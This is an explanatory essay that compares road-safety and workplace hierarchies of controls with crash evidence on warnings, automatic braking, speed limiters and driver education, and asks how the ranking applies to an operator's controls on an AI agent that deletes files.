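# Does road safety's ranking of design above warnings and education hold for AI deployment controls?

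## The road-safety ranking and its origin in workplace safety

Road-safety practitioners, who work to reduce traffic deaths and injuries, commonly rank changes to roads and vehicles first, warnings given to drivers in the moment lower, and driver education last. They adapted this ranking from workplace safety, where it is called the "hierarchy of controls". In both fields, a hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a fast vehicle, and a control is any measure that makes harm from a hazard less likely or less severe. Organisations that deploy AI systems also face hazards, such as a model that can delete files, and they too can redesign the system, warn its users or train their staff. Whether they should follow the road-safety ranking depends on the reasons behind it.

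Minnesota's transportation department found that 70 percent of the fatal and serious-injury crashes on Highway 14 resulted from a vehicle crossing the centreline. An agency can respond to this problem by changing the road, either by setting the opposing lanes further apart or by building a barrier between them. It can also warn drivers with rumble strips or run a campaign against careless overtaking. *Safe System Roadway Design Hierarchy* (Hopwood, Little and Gaines, 2024), a guide for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US roads agency, reports that Minnesota banned passing, painted an eight-foot buffer between the two directions and laid rumble strips along each side. Fatal and serious-injury crashes fell to zero, but nobody can say how much each measure contributed because all three were introduced together.

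Suppose a company asks an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by issuing its own commands to a computer, to clear old files from a shared drive. The agent might delete something the company needs. The company could give the agent an account that cannot delete files, or let it work only on a copy of the drive. Either would be a structural limit, a control built into an AI system or its surroundings that works whether or not the user pays attention. Or the software could ask an employee to confirm each deletion. That is a runtime warning, a message that appears during use and lowers risk only if the user heeds it. Or the company could require staff to read the agent's plan before starting it, and train them to spot a bad one. That is a conduct rule, meaning a policy, duty or training requirement that tells people how to use an AI system. The company is the operator, the person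 or organisation that runs an AI system at work, as distinct from the developer that built the model and from members of the public who use it.

A pop-up box is a warning if the employee can click it away and carry on with the deletion, but it is a hard stop if the software blocks the deletion whatever the employee clicks. A hard stop is a structural limit, even though it looks like a message.

### The workplace hierarchy of controls

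The best-known version of the workplace hierarchy has five levels. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US government's occupational safety research institute, lists them in order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. An employer whose staff wash high windows can use all five.

Elimination removes the hazard. If the staff wash the windows from the ground with a long pole, nobody can fall from a height. Substitution replaces the hazard with a lesser one, for instance a scissor lift in place of a ladder. *Hazard and Risk*, a fact sheet by Canada's national centre for occupational health (CCOHS), gives both examples. The worker on the lift is still high up, and the lift brings new risks, so NIOSH advises employers to compare the new risks with the old before they switch. Engineering controls leave the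 hazard in place but separate the worker from it, as a guardrail does. Administrative controls change how people work, for example through training, a written safe procedure or a rule that only competent staff may do the job. Protective equipment comes last. For window washing, this is a full-body harness with a line to an anchor point, which protects workers only if they wear it.

The order rests on two reasons, which safety bodies do not always distinguish. NIOSH bases it on effort, because the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", while administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. CCOHS puts more weight on the hazard itself, ranking rules and training low because the danger is still there after everyone has learned them. The two reasons usually support the same ranking, but they conflict for a guardrail,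 which leaves the height unchanged but requires no effort from the worker. The guardrail's high rank suggests that effort counts for more.

NIOSH also says that a good engineering control blocks the hazard at its source, resists tampering, needs little action from the user and does not make the work harder. It tends to cost more at the start than training or protective equipment but less to run, especially where it protects many workers. A control can fail to meet these conditions. For example, a machine guard that slows the job down gives workers a motive to remove it.

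Workplace-safety guidance treats the hierarchy more as an order in which to consider controls than as a prediction of which of two controls will work better. CCOHS tells employers to begin at the top, ask whether each level is feasible, and keep adding controls until the protection is adequate. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from the US workplace regulator OSHA, points out that an exhaust fan, which is an engineering control, depends on training, inspection and maintenance. *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls* (2024), an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, argues that a well-designed administrative control will often outperform a poorly designed engineering one.

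Safety organizations differ on where warnings belong in the hierarchy of controls. OSHA classes them as administrative controls, alongside procedures and training, and includes "computer messages" among its examples. The Canadian standard CSA 1002 puts alarms and warning signs in a separate layer between engineering and administrative controls, as does a chart from WorkSafe Saskatchewan (2026). The American standard ANSI Z10 also gives warnings their own level. An article in Occupational Health & Safety explains the middle position by noting that a siren or light is a physical part of the workplace, like a guardrail, but protects only workers who respond to it. By the same logic, training ranks lowest because it leaves the surroundings unchanged and asks the most of people. The article adds that an alarm that sounds only when the danger is present holds attention better than a permanent sign,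 but that too many alarms also cause fatigue. It argues from principle and offers no measurements, but it anticipates much of what has since become familiar with warnings on computer screens.

An older US military standard, *MIL-STD-882C*, has a shorter sequence: design for minimum risk, then safety devices, then warning devices, then procedures and training. An AI operator who put structural limits first, runtime warnings next and conduct rules last would follow nearly the same order. The choice of version matters for AI because all versions of the ranking place design above warnings and training, but only some place warnings above training. An operator using OSHA's worksheet would rank a confirmation message and a training course equally.

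### Energy as the agent of injury

Road safety borrowed the workplace list, but it also had a theory of injury, which the American physician William Haddon developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Epidemiologists explain a disease by the interaction of a host, an agent and an environment. In an infection, the agent is a microbe. Haddon argued that in an injury, the agent is energy. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) name mechanical energy as the agent in most injuries, including those from vehicles, falls and weapons, and heat, electricity and ionising radiation as the agents in burns, electrocutions and radiation damage. Energy causes harm when it reaches the body in amounts, or at rates, that the body cannot withstand.

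The rate at which energy reaches the body matters as much as the amount. Baker and Haddon cite Hugh De Haven's work on people who had survived falls from as high as 150 feet, and John Stapp, who went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, properly strapped in, without permanent injury. They concluded that most fatal injuries were therefore preventable even where the crash was not. A moving vehicle's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is the mass and v the speed, so a car at 60 miles per hour carries four times the energy it carries at 30. Slowing traffic therefore directly reduces the energy that causes injury.

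Haddon drew ten strategies from this model. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, single out the first, which is to keep the energy from building up. For a dangerous product, that can mean not making it. The fifth is to separate the energy from the people it could hurt, either in space, as a pavement does, or in time, as a traffic signal does. Other strategies slow the release of energy, make the body more resistant or improve treatment afterwards. An engineer can use the list to look for ways to interrupt the energy's path from source to body for any hazard.

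The reason to prefer guardrails to driving lessons comes from Haddon's distinction between passive and active measures, not from the list of strategies itself. A passive measure protects people without their cooperation, while an active one requires them to do something, often every time. Baker and Haddon give the example of drinking water. A city can purify its supply, which is a passive measure, or tell residents to boil their water, which relies on an active one. In a car, the airbag is passive and the seat belt is active. Baker and Haddon preferred passive protection wherever it was feasible. In support, they mention that the buzzers and lights carmakers added to 1972 models to remind people to buckle up had no substantial effect on belt use.

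Baker and Haddon also argued, in a point people still often miss, that the most important cause of a harm need not be the best place to intervene. Many crashes begin with a drunk or inexperienced driver, but that doesn't mean the remedy must be to change drivers. An airbag or a good guardrail works whether the crash began with drink, a burst tyre or ice. Anyone who reasons that users need more training because most mishaps with an AI tool come from careless users is making the inference that Baker and Haddon rejected.

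The passive-active distinction applies more widely than the energy model. Haddon and Baker's own example of a passive measure concerns germs and involves no mechanical energy. Denying an agent permission to delete files is passive protection in the same sense. The energy model is harder to apply to AI. Baker and Haddon held that it extended closely to poisoning and drowning, and Runyan and Baker think Haddon's framework can help with almost any public health problem, but in all those cases harm depends on some physical thing reaching a body or failing to reach it. A deleted file or bad advice has no such path for an engineer to measure and block.

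### Rankings made for roads

For most of the twentieth century, American road safety followed the "three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement, without ranking them. *The Safe Systems Pyramid* (Ederer, Panik and colleagues, 2023) traces the list to a planner named Julien Harvey in 1923. Sidney Williams of the National Safety Council promised in 1935 that balancing the three would halve deaths, and thought drivers and pedestrians mattered more than the car or the highway. Ederer and colleagues object that the three are not equally effective, though the list implies they are.

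The workplace hierarchy's ranking of controls fits driving fairly well. CCOHS applies it to winter driving for work: staying off the road in extreme weather (elimination), taking public transport (substitution), fitting winter tyres (engineering) and training the driver (administrative). In *Integrating Urban Road Safety and Sustainable Transportation Policy Through the Hierarchy of Hazard Controls*, McLeod and Curtis (2022) identified 196 sources and sorted the measures by level of control, aiming to join road safety to wider transport and environmental policy. The sorting took judgement. For example, they classed a shift to ridesharing or autonomous vehicles as substitution because someone other than the traveller then owns and controls the vehicle, but conceded that some of the change in risk might be better classed as engineering. They also noted that many narrow safety measures appear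 to burden others or to set off risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks.

Ederer and colleagues thought the workplace levels incomplete for roads, mainly because they lump road engineering together with vehicle engineering. Automatic braking helps only where a vehicle has it, while a redesigned street affects everyone who travels along it. They therefore combined the workplace hierarchy with the Health Impact Pyramid, which the physician Thomas Frieden published in 2010 to rank public health programmes by how many people they benefit and how little effort they ask of each. The resulting pyramid has the first priority at its base:

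| Tier | Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | Socioeconomic factors | Affordable housing near public transport; zoning that reduces driving |
| 2 | Built environment | Roundabouts; speed humps; raised crosswalks |
| 3 | Latent safety measures | Airbags; automatic emergency braking; speed governors |
| 4 | Active safety measures | Seat belts; helmets; collision warnings; stop signs |
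| 5 (top) | Education | Driver education; "slow down" campaigns |

"Latent" here means roughly what Haddon meant by "passive". Ederer and colleagues suggest that regulation could move measures from the active tier to the latent one, for instance by requiring steering wheels that detect alcohol without the driver's help.

The pyramid's fourth tier includes both seat belts and collision warnings because each depends on the individual. A driver buckles a belt out of habit before the trip, and it then physically restrains the body even if the driver never notices the danger. A collision warning helps only if the driver hears it in an emergency and brakes or steers in time. Belts resemble protective equipment, which NIOSH puts below administrative controls such as training, but the pyramid puts belts above education. The lower end of the ranking therefore seems less settled than the upper end.

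A control's place in the pyramid also doesn't measure how well it works, as Ederer and colleagues acknowledge. They expect measures near the base to reach so many more people that the total benefit is larger, even where the effect on each person is smaller. That can be true, but it depends on the figures, and the paper is conceptual and analyses no data of its own.

FHWA's version, which Hopwood and colleagues set out in 2024, has four tiers and cites both the workplace hierarchy and the pyramid. It supports the Safe System Approach, a policy of designing roads so that ordinary human mistakes do not kill. Tier 1 removes severe conflicts by separating road users in space, for example with a median barrier or a protected bicycle lane. Tier 2 reduces vehicle speeds. Tier 3 separates users in time, chiefly with signals. Tier 4 increases attentiveness and awareness through measures such as rumble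 strips and better markings. Tiers 1 and 3 reflect Haddon's fifth strategy, and tier 2 reflects his concern with the amount of energy. Planners should consider tier 1 first, but they may combine tiers or use a lower one as a stopgap, such as painting a centreline buffer now and building the barrier once funding is available.

The upper tiers are less physical than they sound. Tier 2 includes setting an appropriate speed limit, which is a rule that drivers can break. Tier 3 includes traffic signals, which drivers can ignore. Ederer and colleagues instead put stop signals in their fourth tier, beside collision warnings. Two rankings with a shared origin can thus disagree about where traffic signals belong, and people who sort AI controls into levels can expect similar disagreements.

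Practice also differs from the stated preference. FHWA's *The Highway Safety Improvement Program (HSIP) 2023* counted federally funded safety projects by tier. Of those it could classify, half (1,335) were in tier 4 and 904 were in tier 1. Projects that fitted several tiers were counted in the highest, so the method favoured the upper tiers. Tier 1 received more money, $928 million against $737 million for tier 4. The average tier 4 project cost $744,000, less than half the tier 1 average, so signs and markings go up in many places where rebuilding a junction would be too expensive.

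The tiers were still in official use in October 2025, when a project template from FHWA (2025) rated a head start for pedestrians at traffic lights against each of them. Federal policy has since become less clear. On 5 August 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation, which oversees FHWA, announced a new national strategy in *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases New Strategy to Deliver Safer Roads* (2026). According to Streetsblog USA's *Trump’s New ‘Roadway Safety Strategy’ Leaves Out The Good Parts* (2026), a critical account from a news site that favours safer street design, the strategy puts enforcement ahead of design and omits speed cameras, but still uses the Safe System label.

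FHWA's four tiers rank only infrastructure measures. They exclude airbags, automatic braking and driver education, so they support choosing a barrier over a warning sign but give no grounds for ranking warning signs above driver education. The road field relies on the pyramid for the full order, from design through warnings to education. The pyramid's creators based it on arguments about effort and exposure that they took from public health and workplace safety.

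## What the ranking claims, and what road evidence supports

A planner who hears "design first, warnings next, education last" can take it in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

The ranking may be an order in which to consider controls, which is how CCOHS tells employers to use the workplace hierarchy. In that case, it doesn't predict which of two particular measures will work better, so a study in which a warning beat a design change would not refute it. It would be bad advice only if planners who followed it ended up with worse protection than planners who started elsewhere, for instance with the measure with the best test results.

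The ranking may instead order controls by reach, the share of exposures to a hazard in which a control is at work. A speed hump acts on every car that crosses it, while a road-safety course acts only on drivers who took it, remember it and apply it that day. Ederer and colleagues argue mainly from reach, and they tell engineers to check separately how effective each measure is. For example, they expect a redesigned street to prevent more injuries than a police officer with a radar gun, because the redesign lowers everybody's speed while the officer stops only the fastest drivers.

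The ranking may instead order controls by effect, meaning the share of harm each one prevents where it is in use. Ederer and colleagues describe the workplace hierarchy this way, from most to least effective, but don't make the same claim for the pyramid. People who say that engineering "works better" than warnings usually mean that it has a larger effect, and crash data can test that claim more directly than the other readings of the ranking.

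Reach and effect combine by multiplication:

harm prevented = reach × effect

Suppose every car had a warning that prevents 27 percent of rear-end crashes, and 40 percent of cars had automatic braking that prevents 50 percent. The warning would prevent 27 percent of all rear-end crashes (1.00 × 0.27) and the braking 20 percent (0.40 × 0.50). Braking is more effective in each car that has it, but the warning would prevent more crashes overall until 54 percent of cars had braking. The two effects come from a real study, but the 40 percent is invented. The calculation assumes that cars with braking get into dangerous situations as often as other cars. If cautious people buy the safest cars, braking will be present in fewer than 40 percent of those situations. A company could make the same comparison between a block on deletions that covers one of its AI agents and a confirmation message that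 covers all of them.

### Four premises behind the ranking

The case for expecting design to come out ahead, before anyone looks at crash data, rests on four premises:

1. A built-in control stays in place, and somebody can check that it is there.
2. A control that needs attention or memory fails more often than one that does not.
3. The hazard does not adapt to the control or move somewhere else.
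4. People can reduce the hazard without losing most of the benefit that comes with it.

A guardrail on a mountain road satisfies all four premises. An inspector can see whether it is there, it works even if the driver is asleep, the drop behind it doesn't move, and traffic still gets through. Other controls satisfy only some of the premises. A control that people can remove loses reach. A warning to alert and practised people may have nearly as much effect as a design change. Where the hazard adapts or moves, multiplying reach by effect overstates the benefit, because some of the harm turns up in another place, product or time (displacement). And if a control takes away most of what people wanted from an activity, they will refuse it or press for its removal. The fourth premise is already doubtful for an AI agent that has to delete files to do its job.

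### Warnings and automatic braking

Rear-end crashes allow the closest comparison between a warning and a built-in control, because carmakers have sold the same models with forward collision warning alone, with the warning plus automatic emergency braking, or with neither. The warning beeps or flashes when the car is closing too fast on the one ahead but leaves the driver to brake, while automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself.

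Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared cars that had these optional systems with cars of the same models without them, using police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. The warning alone cut the rate at which cars ran into the back of another vehicle by 27 percent, and the warning with braking cut it by 50 percent. For crashes that injured someone, the reductions were 20 and 56 percent. Cicchino adjusted for other influences on crash risk, but people who pay extra for a safety option may still drive differently from people who don't.

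Cicchino also studied a Volvo system that braked without first warning the driver and worked only at speeds up to 19 miles per hour. It still cut striking crashes by 43 percent, more than the warning did. Volvo fitted the system as standard, so owners had not chosen it as an option, but this meant Cicchino had to compare the Volvos with other makers' luxury cars.

However, cars with both warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20 percent more often. A plausible reason is that a car that brakes hard by itself gives the driver behind less time to react. If so, the system replaced some crashes into the car ahead with crashes from behind. Cars with the warning alone were hit from behind 13 percent less often. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so suppose that a car without either system is equally likely to be either. Warning plus braking then reduces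 its rear-end crashes by 15 percent overall, the average of a 50 percent fall in striking other cars and a 20 percent rise in being struck. The warning alone reduces them by 20 percent. On this rough estimate, the warning alone does better than warning plus braking, although braking should regain some of its advantage as more of the cars behind have automatic braking too.

A much larger study found a bigger advantage for braking over warnings alone. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles to police reports from 13 states. The study came from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US vehicle-safety regulator pool their data. They estimated that the warning alone reduced striking crashes by 16 percent, and that warning plus braking reduced them by 49 percent.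 They had no mileage figures, so they compared each group's striking crashes with the number of times its cars were hit from behind, which they used as a measure of how much those cars were on the road.

This method assumes that the equipment doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind, and Cicchino's results cast doubt on that. If braking causes 20 percent more of these crashes, the 49 percent reduction shrinks to about 39 percent (1 − 0.51 × 1.20). If the warning prevents 13 percent of them, its 16 percent reduction grows to about 27 percent (1 − 0.84 × 0.87), which is the figure Cicchino reached. But the cars in Cicchino's groups may have been driven different distances or on busier roads. In that case, Aukema and colleagues' method removes a distortion that Cicchino's left in, and their original figures are more accurate.

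Both the published and the adjusted figures show that cars with automatic braking hit other cars less often than cars with only a warning, so the ranking holds for this crash type. The size of that difference determines how many cars need braking before it prevents more crashes than a warning fitted to every car. That share is a third with Aukema and colleagues' published figures and about 70 percent with the adjusted ones.

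Newer data can't narrow this down, because carmakers have almost stopped selling the warning alone. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles, but the recent models included too few warning-only cars to analyse separately. It again found a 49 percent reduction for warning plus braking, rising from 46 percent in the oldest models to 52 percent in the newest. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55 percent reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

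Effectiveness varies considerably around these averages. Aukema and colleagues put the effect of warning plus braking at 50 percent on straight roads but 34 percent on curves, and at 34 percent for drivers aged 75 and over. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found cars with automatic braking overrepresented in striking crashes that involved older drivers, curves or wintry surfaces. That study counted crashes and did not measure effectiveness directly, but it also suggests that automatic braking works less well for older drivers and on curves. Automatic braking for pedestrians, a similar technology, reduced crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 percent in the larger 2025 study.

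Systems that address drifting out of a lane have a smaller effect still. A lane departure warning alerts the driver, and lane keeping assistance steers the car back. The warning alone had no clear effect on crashes in which a single car left the road in any of the PARTS studies that examined it. Lane keeping assistance had a small effect. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, estimated that it reduced fatal crashes of this kind by 24 percent, but with so few cases that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 percent.

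Heavy trucks are an exception to this pattern. *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, describes Eric Teoh's comparison of trucks from 62 carriers over more than two billion miles. Trucks with only a warning system had 22 percent fewer crashes of all kinds than trucks with neither warnings nor automatic braking, while trucks with automatic braking had 12 percent fewer. The two systems had nearly the same results for rear-end crashes.

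| Crash type | Reduction with warning alone | Reduction with automatic intervention | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car strikes another from behind | 27% | 50% | Cicchino |
| Car strikes another from behind | 16% | 49% | Aukema and colleagues |
| Heavy truck strikes another vehicle from behind | 44% | 41% | IIHS |
| Single car leaves the road | 3% (could be zero) | 8% | Aukema and colleagues |
| Single car leaves the road | 2% (could be zero) | 5% | PARTS (98 million vehicles) |

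IIHS had not expected the truck result, and suggests that truck drivers may differ from car drivers or that the carriers' systems varied. Supervision may also explain it. The data came from SmartDrive, which runs a video-based safety programme for commercial fleets, so many of these drivers probably knew that someone might review their driving. A professional whose employer trains and monitors them may act on a warning that a commuter would ignore. Teoh did not test this, but if it is right, the premise about attention is weaker for supervised staff than for the public. An operator's employees are supervised more like truck drivers than like commuters.

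The table is also evidence against reading the ranking as an order of effectiveness across different hazards. Forward collision warnings prevent a larger share of the crashes they target than lane keeping assistance does of the crashes it targets, although the pyramid puts such warnings a tier below automatic systems. An engineer would learn more about a control's effect from a trial of it than from knowing whether it is built in.

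### Controls that drivers can switch off

New technology takes years to spread. Scharber reports that 20 percent of US passenger vehicles of model year 2016 had a lane departure warning and 9 percent had lane keeping assistance. By model year 2023 the shares were 88 and 79 percent, so the warning had gone from more than twice as common to only slightly more common. Shares among all cars in use change more slowly, because old cars stay on the road.

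A fitted system also has to be switched on to work. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 500 German truck drivers, in which 56 percent said they turned lane keeping off. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems* reports that 34 percent of British drivers and 16 percent of Australian drivers admitted to turning off automatic braking. These figures don't measure the share of driving time without the system, which is needed to calculate reach.

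PARTS recorded which cars had a system but not whether it was on at the time of the crash, so its percentages include drivers who had switched it off. Aukema and colleagues mention that drivers may turn lane systems off half the time. If so, the 8 percent they found for lane keeping would correspond to roughly 16 percent where it was on. In the formula, the 8 percent should be multiplied by the share of cars that have the system, or the 16 percent by the share of driving with it on. Multiplying the 8 percent by the share of driving with it on would count the switched-off cars twice.

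Drivers turn these systems off because of false alarms, constant beeping and steering corrections that feel excessive, according to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*. Some of these complaints are fair. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, found one car model displaying the wrong speed limit a quarter of the time. *Is technology ruining new cars?*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, says European rules require four mandatory systems, including automatic braking and speed assistance, to come on every time the car starts. A driver can turn one off, but only for that journey.

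New York City went further and installed a limiting version of intelligent speed assistance in its own vehicles. Intelligent speed assistance compares a vehicle's speed with the local limit, then either informs the driver (the advisory version) or holds the vehicle back (the limiting version). The city's system stops a vehicle from accelerating past a set margin over the limit but does not apply the brakes. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) analysed 270 of these vehicles. The share of driving time at more than 11 miles per hour over the limit fell by 64 percent after the city activated the system, and a comparison with matched vehicles without it showed a similar difference.

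Speeding fell by 82 percent on 50 mph roads and about 50 percent on 25 mph local roads. Speed cameras on the local roads already enforced the same threshold, which may explain why the limiter added less there. Speeding fell about as much in a separate group of 130 vehicles driven by habitual speeders as in the main group. The study measured speeding, not crashes. It also had no group with advisory assistance, so it cannot show how much better a limiter is than a warning.

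City drivers cannot switch the limiter off, because the fleet department controls it centrally, but they can press a button that lifts the limit for 15 seconds in an emergency. Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reported that drivers in an earlier test of 50 vehicles deactivated the cap hundreds of times in four months. Yet Yahoodik and colleagues note that vehicles in that test stayed within the set speeds 99 percent of the time. A short override that expires by itself seems to have weakened the control only slightly.

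Cost also affects reach. Yahoodik and colleagues point out that installing a limiter takes hours and hundreds of dollars per vehicle, while rebuilding a road takes years and millions of dollars. Ederer and colleagues argue that a redesigned street protects everyone who uses it, but this applies only to the streets an agency has rebuilt. A city that can afford to rebuild only a few streets may protect more journeys by fitting limiters to its vehicles first.

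The seat-belt interlock shows how a control can suddenly lose its coverage. Under a federal rule, most new American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Belt use was much higher in these cars than in earlier ones that only buzzed. But owners resented the device, which could mistake a bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger, and some disconnected it. In October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it.

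An engineer who looked only at the interlock's effect would have kept it. But a built-in control is supposed to stay in place, and the interlock didn't, because owners could cut a wire and voters could complain to Congress. New York's employees could do neither, or at least not as easily, and the limiter still let them drive where they needed to go.

### Messages on road signs

Forward collision warnings, which sound when a car is at risk of hitting something, have a better record than the many road-safety messages that appear whether or not danger is near.

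Hall and Madsen (2022), in *Roadside safety messages increase crashes by distracting drivers*, studied electronic highway signs that showed Texas drivers how many people had died on the state's roads that year. From August 2012, the transportation department displayed this count for one week each month, the week before a regular commission meeting. They could therefore compare crashes on the same stretch of road in weeks with and without the message, controlling for hour, day of the week, weather and holidays.

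In campaign weeks, when electronic signs displayed the number of traffic deaths, crashes rose by 1.52 percent within five kilometres after a sign, according to the part of Hall and Madsen's *Science* paper reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Do Electronic Signs Displaying Number of Traffic Fatalities Actually Cause More Crashes?* Engineers did not show the count during every hour of those weeks. After allowing for that, Hall and Madsen estimated that displaying it raised crashes by 4.5 percent over the next ten kilometres. They estimated that the message caused about 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year in Texas.

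They checked whether those weeks were more dangerous anyway. Crashes did not rise on the roads leading up to the signs, and the same weeks had been no worse before the campaign began. They attribute the increase to the message making drivers anxious and distracting them. The largest increase came in January, when the signs showed the previous year's full total. In February, when the new count was lowest, there were slightly fewer crashes than usual. The increase was concentrated on more complex stretches of road, where distraction is most dangerous.

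At least 28 states had shown such messages by then, and Hall and Madsen estimate that about 90 million drivers had been exposed to them. Because the effect was negative, reaching so many drivers made matters worse. Reading the ranking as an order of reach does not protect a planner from this kind of mistake.

*Messaging and Driving* (Cardazzi, 2021) found a milder result in Virginia. Crashes and speed did not differ significantly between signs showing safety slogans and signs showing their usual messages, such as travel times. Signs that alternated between several pages of text did raise crashes, by the equivalent of about 1.5 percent of the state's 2019 total. Cardazzi suggests that reading a changing sign may distract drivers more than a grim message does. The study compared slogans with other messages rather than with a blank sign, and Cardazzi advises leaving signs blank more often. Cardazzi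 disagrees with Hall and Madsen about the cause, but neither study found that general safety messages made roads safer.

Frightening messages don't reliably help either. *Threat appeals in health communication* describes decades of inconsistent results for road-safety messages that dwell on the consequences of a crash. These messages can work well when they also persuade people they can drive more safely. Otherwise they may do nothing, or make some people defensive.

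The pyramid's active tier is therefore too broad to predict how well a measure will work. It includes collision warnings, which cut striking crashes by 16 to 27 percent in cars. It would also include a roadside message that raises crashes, if that message counts as a warning. Much depends on whether the warning arrives when the driver can act on it, which fits Occupational Health & Safety's preference for alarms over permanent signs.

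### Education, rules and penalties

Driver education has the weakest evidence of benefit. In 2001, Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan reviewed trials of school driver education for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of health studies. They found no evidence that it reduced crashes, but it led teenagers to get their licences earlier. Earlier licensing puts more teenagers on the road, which could outweigh a small improvement in how each of them drives. A later Cochrane review by Katharine Ker and colleagues also found no convincing reduction in crashes from courses for licensed drivers.

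Enforced rules, however, do appear to reduce road deaths. Cardazzi's survey of earlier research cites two studies in which laws requiring seat belts or motorcycle helmets reduced deaths. It also cites a study of bans on texting while driving, in which crashes fell at first but soon returned to their old level, and the effect depended on how strictly police enforced the ban. When Oregon sharply cut its police force, crashes with injuries and deaths increased. In Iran, *Impact of law enforcement and increased traffic fines policy* examined deaths before and after a new traffic law in 2011 and higher fines in 2016. Total road deaths fell, though not on local rural roads. Other changes in the country at the same time could explain the fall, but it is consistent with the American studies.

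Putting "education and rules" in one bottom tier hides the difference between them. Education depends on people remembering what they learned and choosing to apply it. An enforced rule gives drivers a reason to comply even if they disagree with it, though that reason weakens when enforcement does. Ederer and colleagues partly separate the two by putting police enforcement in the active tier, above education. They put speed cameras in the latent tier because a camera does not depend on an officer deciding whom to stop.

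Seat belts are the hardest case for reading the ranking as an order of effectiveness. They are an active measure, because users must fasten them, while airbags are passive. Yet Charles Kahane estimated for the US vehicle-safety regulator in 2015 that belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved by vehicle safety technology since 1960, far more than airbags. That total partly reflects belts' head start of decades and partly their effectiveness, since they hold a body in place in many kinds of crash. Ederer and colleagues call belts highly effective but rank them low because they depend on the user.

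That objection is about how many people the measure protects, and laws raised that number. Once police could fine people for not wearing a seat belt, more people wore one, and a low-tier measure came to protect most people in cars. The premise that controls fail more often when they depend on attention also seems to apply less to a habit like buckling up than to a collision warning.

### Displacement and risk compensation

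The premise that the hazard does not adapt holds for a cliff, but much of the hazard on a road is other drivers, who respond to what engineers do. For example, Cardazzi cites Gallagher and Fisher (2020), who found that removing red-light cameras in Texas cities led to more side-on collisions at junctions and fewer rear-end ones. The cameras had apparently been replacing some side-on collisions with rear-end ones, probably because drivers braked sharply to avoid a fine. A city would still want the cameras if side-on collisions do more harm, but counting only those would overstate the cameras' benefit.

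People can also respond to protection by taking more risks, an effect called risk compensation, which McLeod and Curtis mentioned in their review. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to safer cars in this way, so that pedestrian deaths rose as deaths among people in cars fell. If risk compensation were complete, engineered protection would save no lives on balance. Later evidence does not support an effect that strong. Cohen and Einav's 2003 study of seat-belt laws, one of those Cardazzi cites, found that deaths fell after the laws came in, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

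Drivers do make smaller adjustments. In a Munich trial, taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, drove more aggressively and had about as many crashes as colleagues without them. CarSifu's *Drivers are turning off annoying car safety features, say experts* mentions an IIHS study in which drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, were more likely to break the speed limit. People who like to drive fast may be more likely to use it in the first place, so this is weaker evidence that the technology changed behaviour.

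Some controls leave drivers more room to compensate than others. Better brakes make it less risky to go faster, and the driver is free to do so. A speed limiter takes that option away, although the driver could still follow too closely or look at a phone.

Cicchino and PARTS counted crashes in ordinary driving, so their 50 and 49 percent reductions already account for any extra striking crashes caused by owners who became less careful because they had automatic braking. The figures leave out any extra harm in other kinds of crash, just as they leave out the additional hits from behind. Test-track results don't account for owners driving less carefully, because engineers, not owners, choose the speed.

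## How AI controls fit the ranking

Several rankings of controls were made for AI or extend to it, and all put design ahead of information for users. They differ on what counts as design. Two favour changes inside the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data. Another puts conventional engineering around the model first. A company choosing between a better-trained agent and one whose account cannot delete files could make opposite choices depending on which ranking it used.

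### Safe design, guards and information

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC rank safety measures for products in general. Their guide for committees that draft safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for end users third. Inherently safe design means changing a product's design or operating characteristics to remove a hazard or reduce the risk. For example, a toymaker can leave out parts small enough to choke on. A screwed-down cover over the battery is a guard, and an age label on the box is information.

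The guide gives durability as the reason for this order. Measures inherent in a product are likely to remain effective, whereas guards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. The road ranking rests on a similar premise, that a built-in control stays in place and somebody can check that it is there. The guide covers checking separately, where it calls for committees to write verifiable requirements. For a toy, durability and checking both favour leaving out small parts, because a part that was never included cannot come loose later, and anyone can see that it is missing.

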